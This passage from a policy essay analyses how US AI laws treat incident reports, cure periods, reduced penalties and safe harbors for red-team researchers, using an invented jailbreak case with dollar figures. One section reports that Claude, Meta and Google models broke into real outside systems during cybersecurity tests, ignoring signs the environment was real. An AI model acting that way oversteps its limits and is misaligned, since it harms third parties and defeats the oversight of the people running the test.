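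Outsiders can also report incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a limited review of particular systems to continuous checks designed to catch a developer that is trying to deceive the auditor. These auditors might find incidents that the developer had missed or decided not to report.

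The federal bill would make something like this mandatory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed outside organization would assess each developer at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

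The U.S. House text gives its broadest legal protection to these assessors and offers developers no similar immunity. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, lawsuits against the assessor over deaths or serious injuries would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection could attract organizations that fear ruinous lawsuits. It would also leave a careless assessor with little liability, so the government would have to rely mainly on its power to revoke the assessor's license.

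The bill's only cure provision would apply in an emergency. The secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the developer would get that chance after the order took effect. The Texas cure period has no exception for emergencies.

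### Do developers disclose incidents without a shield?

AI developers sometimes disclose incidents involving their own models. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models ignored signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

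California's law probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of this. The disclosures described no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, so the deception category doesn't seem to apply either. The federal bill might have required reports, depending on whether a model that attacks the wrong target is under its developer's control.

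These disclosures show that at least some developers will publish embarrassing information even without a use limit or a promise of forgiveness. Anthropic had other reasons to publish. The companies whose systems its models entered might have discovered the intrusions themselves, and a developer that markets itself as careful would suffer more from a cover-up than from an admission. Publishing a detailed account also let Anthropic explain the incidents in its own words.

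Developers may still need legal protection, because disclosure carried relatively little risk in these cases, where the known damage was limited. A developer whose model had contributed to a death would face a much harder choice, and its lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible. We also can't tell from a few candid reports what share of incidents comes to light, because we don't know how many went undisclosed.

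The disclosures weaken the case for generous protection. If developers already publish incidents like these, a law that forgave every reported violation would often reward them for disclosures they would have made anyway. A legislature could start with confidentiality and a narrow use limit for near misses, then see whether developers report events they had previously kept quiet.

### Can victims still get the evidence?

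The strongest objection to protected reports is that they can keep evidence from the people an incident has hurt. An injured person usually can't examine a developer's servers or know what its engineers discovered before a release. If the developer's most candid account of the incident can't be used in court, the victim may be unable to prove negligence.

A use limit can protect a report while leaving the facts behind it open to the courts. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will require companies such as power suppliers and hospitals to report serious cyberattacks to the federal government. Nobody can demand such a report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and the same protection covers drafts and other documents that a company created solely to prepare the report. The act doesn't protect documents that the company created for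 any other purpose.

Suppose a developer tells the government that an engineer turned off a safety filter on 3 May and nobody noticed until 9 May. Under a rule like this, a victim couldn't show the jury that report, but could still demand the server logs for those six days, read the engineers' messages, and question the engineer under oath. The developer couldn't protect the logs by attaching them to its report.

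U.S. law makes a similar distinction after aviation accidents. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Excluding the conclusions lets the board speak frankly about causes without deciding who has to pay.

How much a use limit harms victims depends on what it excludes. A rule that excludes only the report itself does them fairly little harm. A broader rule might also exclude any evidence that someone found because of the report, such as server logs. Victims would then have to prove that they could have discovered the logs independently, and a developer could dispute that for years.

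Even a narrow rule doesn't help people who never learn that an incident occurred. Confidentiality can harm them more than a use limit, because they can't request logs from an incident they don't know about. A law could require the developer to notify anyone it knows was harmed and to preserve the relevant records for several years. These requirements would make reporting more expensive, and some developers might report less, but without them the protection could defeat valid claims.

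This arrangement still leaves victims much better off than Illinois SB 3444 would have, because that bill would have taken away the claim itself. A developer protected by a use limit can still lose a lawsuit, though not because of what it wrote in the report.

### Protecting outside researchers

People outside the company find many flaws, and they face legal risks too. Developers' terms of service often prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. A developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

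*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, protects researchers from losing their accounts. Because a developer might favor friendly researchers, universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies.

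More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support. Several companies had already promised not to take action over ordinary security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but these promises often didn't cover research on what a model says or does, including jailbreaks.

Federal law offers researchers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law that prohibits breaking digital locks. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because the main obstacles seemed to be companies' terms of service rather than that law.

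Legal protection for researchers makes it more likely that someone will discover a hidden flaw, which gives the developer a reason to report it first. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of discovery is also what makes a reduced penalty attractive. Unlike protection for developers, protection for researchers doesn't excuse the developer from any liability or take evidence away from victims.

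Once a researcher reports a specific flaw, the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know, which matters wherever liability depends on what the developer knew. Developers may therefore be reluctant to invite reports about dangerous behavior even when they welcome reports about conventional software bugs.

Longpre and colleagues extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), recommending a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs, and a coordination center that passes reports to every developer whose model might be affected. At present, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five models may have to contact five companies, each with its own rules.

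A criminal could pose as a researcher to claim these protections, and publishing a working jailbreak too early could help attackers. The proposed safe harbor therefore requires researchers to follow rules such as reporting a flaw to the developer before making it public, and it wouldn't cover someone who used the flaw to steal data. Developers would also need staff to sort through mistaken or duplicate reports, as copyright hosts do with takedown notices. But a developer that wrongly rejects a report leaves the flaw in place, so a legislature might want an independent body to receive a copy and check whether anyone acted on it.

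## How would one flaw be treated under four different clauses?

A developer could owe almost nothing or $100 million for the same failure, depending on how a legislature words a protective clause. The case below, including its dollar amounts and probabilities, is invented.

A large developer releases a model on day 0 and runs it on its own servers. On day 10, one of its tests reveals a jailbreak that gets the model to write programs for seizing control of factory machinery. The developer has a full fix ready on day 55. The case has three versions:

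- No attack: nobody exploits the flaw before the fix.
- Known flaw: on day 30, a user exploits the flaw and wrecks $200 million of factory equipment without injuring anyone.
- No test: the developer never runs the test, and the same attack happens on day 30.

California, New York and Illinois probably wouldn't require a report, whichever of the four clauses applied. All three states share the definition of a critical safety incident in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which doesn't cover a jailbreak that injures nobody and causes $200 million of damage. The developer may therefore tell the authorities nothing unless the clause gives it a reason to.

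### Ordinary negligence

With no safe harbor and no special penalty, the developer owes nothing if no attack occurs, because a negligence claim requires harm. It doesn't have to notify any authority, although failing to warn customers about a known danger could count against it later.

If the attack happens, the factory owners can sue. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of winning if the developer knew about the flaw for 20 days and left the model unchanged. The developer's expected damages are then $120 million. If the developer never ran the test, the owners must first prove that a careful developer would have found the flaw, so their chance falls to 30 percent and the expected damages to $60 million.

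Not testing is therefore better for the developer than testing and waiting. But the developer could restrict the model on day 12 while it works on the fix, which would probably stop the attack. Even if the attacker got through, the developer could show that it had acted quickly. The owners' chance of winning might then be only 10 percent, for expected damages of $20 million.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the Senate product liability bill, a developer would benefit less from not knowing about a flaw. In the text on Congress.wiki, the test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks "at the time of sale or distribution", so the result doesn't depend on what the developer discovered on day 10.

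### A 60-day right to cure

Now suppose a statute prohibits releasing a model with a serious safeguard failure and sets a $40 million penalty. As in Texas, the authority must first send a notice, and the developer avoids the penalty if it fixes the problem within 60 days.

If there is no attack and nobody tells the authority about the flaw, the developer receives no notice and the 60 days never begin. The developer owes nothing, whether it installs the fix on day 55, on day 155 or never.

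Suppose the attack happens, and the authority reads about it and sends a notice on day 40. The developer then has until day 100 to fix the flaw. It finishes on day 55, so it pays no penalty, even though it had known about the flaw for 20 days before the attack. A developer that never tested might start work only when the notice arrives. If the repair again takes 45 days, it finishes on day 85 and also pays no penalty.

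The factory owners can still sue, because waiving a public penalty doesn't cancel private damages unless the clause says so. A legislature should make this explicit. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) says that the state's AI chapter provides no basis for a private lawsuit "for a violation of this chapter or any other law." This probably doesn't bar ordinary negligence claims, but a developer could argue that it does. New York's law says more clearly that it doesn't limit existing rights or remedies.

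The developer's expected costs are the same here as under ordinary negligence. The $40 million penalty makes no difference to a developer that can finish a repair within 60 days of being told to.

### Immunity for published documents

Under the next rule, a developer that published its safety documents before release is immune from the victims' claims unless it was reckless. There is no public penalty. The rule is broader than the two bills that resemble it, because the RISE Act covers only professionals' use of AI and SB 3444 would leave $200 million of property damage to ordinary law.

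The developer has to publish its documents but doesn't have to report the flaw to anyone. Even if the rule included the U.S. Senate bill's 30-day deadline for updating documents, the update wouldn't be due until day 40, ten days after the attack.

If the developer knew about the flaw, the factory owners can argue that leaving it in place for 20 days was reckless. Suppose they have a 40 percent chance of proving this, which makes the expected damages $80 million. If the developer never tested, it didn't know about the flaw, and the owners have almost no case unless it ignored clear warning signs. Restricting the model on day 12 would also have protected the developer, but by not testing it gets the same protection without having to restrict the model.

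The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a developer's other duties. This kind of immunity would remove most of that backstop.

### A reduced penalty for reporting

The last rule has the same $40 million penalty but reduces it to $4 million if the developer restricts the dangerous feature within 48 hours of discovering the flaw, reports the flaw within 72 hours and fixes it within 60 days. These deadlines fall on days 12, 13 and 70. Victims keep their claims even if the developer meets all three.

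The EPA's Audit Policy is similar but allows 21 days to report, so here the report would be due on day 31, the day after the attack.

If there is no attack, the developer reports the flaw and pays $4 million. If the authority had a 20 percent chance of discovering the flaw without a report, staying silent would have an expected cost of $8 million, so reporting is cheaper.

Restricting the model would probably prevent the attack. If the attacker finds a way around the restriction, the developer still gets the reduced penalty because it reported the flaw before the harm. It faces a $4 million penalty plus $20 million in expected damages, for a total of $24 million. A developer that never tested has made no report, so it faces the full $40 million penalty plus $60 million in expected damages.

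The table shows what the developer would expect to owe, excluding the costs of testing, restricting and repairing the model. The developer restricts the model on day 12 only under the reduced-penalty rule.

| Rule | No attack | Attack, known flaw | Attack, no test | Whom it must tell | Does it gain by not testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $0 | $120 million | $60 million | No authority | Yes, if it would have left the model unchanged; no, if it would have restricted it |
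| 60-day right to cure | $0 | $120 million, all in damages | $60 million, all in damages | Nobody until it receives a notice, then the authority | Same as under ordinary negligence |
| Immunity for published documents | $0 | $80 million | About $0 | The public, through its safety documents | Yes |
| Reduced penalty for reporting | $4 million | $24 million | $100 million | The authority, by day 13 | No |

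### How much is testing worth to the developer?

When the developer decides whether to test, it doesn't know if there will be an attack. Suppose the model has the flaw and the chance of an attack is 10 percent. Under ordinary negligence, not testing has an expected cost of $6 million. Testing and immediately restricting the model reduces this to $2 million, so the developer would spend up to $4 million on the test, the restriction and the repair. The right to cure gives the same result. Under immunity for published documents, the developer would gain nothing from the work.

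Under the reduced-penalty rule, a developer that doesn't test has a 10 percent chance of owing $100 million and a 90 percent chance of facing only the $8 million expected penalty for a flaw that the authority might find. Its expected cost is $17.2 million. Testing and reporting costs $4 million plus a 10 percent chance of $20 million in expected damages, for an expected total of $6 million. Testing and reporting therefore saves the developer up to $11.2 million in expected costs.

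These estimates assume that restricting the model never stops the attack, so they understate the benefit of acting early. They also assume that the flaw exists, so they overstate the value of testing to a developer that thinks its model is probably sound.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the discount. With a $1 million penalty, the maximum for a first violation of the state frontier laws, a 90 percent discount would make the work worth about $4.2 million, barely more than under negligence alone.

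### When the clock starts

A cure period could start when the developer discovers the flaw instead of when it receives a notice. If the developer found the flaw on day 10, the deadline would be day 70. It would miss that deadline if it started a 45-day repair only after the notice on day 40.

A deadline that runs from discovery gives more time to a developer that never looks for flaws. The EPA, however, counts a violation as discovered once any officer, employee or agent has an "objectively reasonable basis" for believing that it may have occurred. Under that standard, if a support worker recognized the jailbreak on day 4, a 72-hour reporting deadline would expire on day 7, before the managers knew about it.

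An objective test makes it harder to benefit from ignoring warnings, but it also encourages staff to report every suspicion. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports of possible jailbreaks a month, of which 10 are serious. A quick check that catches nine of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce nine real alarms and about 50 false ones. If every alarm required a restriction, customers would lose features about 50 times a month because of false alarms.

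A legislature could start the cure period only once the developer has reproduced the flaw, and set a short deadline for trying to reproduce it. California and New York also let developers amend an incident report when they learn more, which makes an early mistake less serious.

The choice of starting date makes little difference if the developer has no evidence of a flaw, so the clause still needs a duty to test. But the EPA's policy gives no credit for violations found through legally required monitoring. If legislators copied it, a developer that ran a mandatory test and reported the result would get no discount, so an AI clause would have to drop that condition.

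### What interim measures cost

Suppose restricting the feature costs the developer $500,000 a day in lost business. Restricting it from day 12 to day 55 would cost $21.5 million, almost twice the $11.2 million that testing was worth under the reduced-penalty rule. The developer would do better not to test, so an interim duty that is too disruptive can defeat its own purpose. Limiting the feature to verified customers might cost a tenth as much.

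The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow this kind of targeting. The secretary of commerce could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, and would have to state in the order when the restriction ends. This power covers only imminent catastrophic risks, so it would apply to the jailbreak only if the secretary thought the jailbreak could cause far more harm than it did here.

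A provisional order served on day 12 would expire by day 57, two days after the fix. If the developer requested a hearing on day 14, the secretary would have to decide by day 44, and the order would expire by day 51. The flawed model could then return to full use four days before the fix, unless the secretary issued a final order, which can last 90 days. An automatic end date protects a developer from an agency that is slow to lift an order, but the agency must act before that date if the danger remains.

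### Excluded harms and repeat violations

A legislature could exclude serious harm from the right to cure. The developer would then owe the $40 million penalty after the attack, whether or not it had tested. The exclusion would also give developers less reason to admit that their models had contributed to an attack, and the parties could argue over what counts as serious.

The EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm and those that may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment." Under the second exclusion, the developer might get no credit even if it found and fixed the jailbreak before anyone used it. For AI, this would discourage the reports authorities need most. A better exclusion might cover only harm that happened before the report or that the required interim measures would have prevented.

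Repeat violations are harder to define for models than for factories. The EPA denies the discount if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years. If all jailbreaks counted as closely related, a developer that reported one on day 13 would get no discount for the next one, and the companies that test most would lose their protection first. If only an identical prompt counted, a developer could block one wording at a time and claim the discount every time.

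The clause could instead deny credit when the same weakness returns after the developer has certified a fix. The authority would then need technical experts to decide whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness.

### Proof of the fix

*Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154* (2023), part of Texas's privacy law, requires a company to provide documents showing the fix and, if it has the affected consumer's contact details, to tell them it has dealt with the problem. An AI clause could similarly require a developer to notify customers who had relied on the flawed safeguard. Notifying them would cost little, but the developer would have to leave out details that could help attackers.

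The authority may also want an outside tester to confirm the fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions no longer apply. If a tester approved the fix on day 60 and the developer changed its filters on day 75, the approval might no longer be valid for the model customers were using.

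Repeated testing costs money and takes officials' time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposal for government testing before release because it would let developers release a model if the agency missed its deadline. A cure clause that treated a fix as adequate whenever the authority failed to respond would have the same weakness.

### Concealment

Suppose the developer finds the flaw on day 10, says nothing until day 35 and then claims to have found it on day 34. A clause could punish that lie by restoring the full $40 million penalty. The consequence has to be large, because a large developer would hardly worry about the $10,000 to $12,000 that Texas charges for breaking a written statement about a cure.

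The authority needs dated test records to enforce such a clause, so the developer has to keep them. This adds some expense and may make engineers more careful about what they write down. Developers also need protection for honest mistakes about dates. California's and New York's bans on misleading claims about catastrophic risk already exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

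### An expiry date

An expiry date would make legislators review the clause once they have seen how developers use it. Some proposals include a similar limit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, SB 3444 would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would restrict state rules for only three years.

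Drafters also have to specify which event must occur before the clause expires. If the right to cure ended on day 35, the developer could argue that it still applied because the flaw existed on day 0, and the authority could answer that it sent notice on day 40, after the right had ended. A similar dispute would arise under SB 3444 if Congress acted between a model's release and a disaster. Developers would also find it harder to plan for a safeguard that takes years to build if the protection for building it might soon end.

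### Smaller developers

Fixed costs are heaviest for small companies. If an outside test of the fix costs $300,000, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.06 percent of it on the test, while one with $10 million spends 3 percent. A small developer may also have nobody available to assess a suspected flaw over a weekend, which makes a 72-hour deadline harder to meet.

California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 simplified the transparency report for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes reduced the burden on companies, but they also reduced early warnings and weakened the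 incentive to comply.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of size for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act measures size by three years of revenue and AI spending together, and developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. A developer with $100 million in revenue each year and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not in California.

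A legislature could give small developers simpler forms, more time to document a fix, and a public fund to pay for outside testing. The legislature has less reason to excuse them from restricting a dangerous feature. A jailbreak in a small company's model could wreck the same $200 million of equipment, and that company is less likely to be able to pay for the damage.
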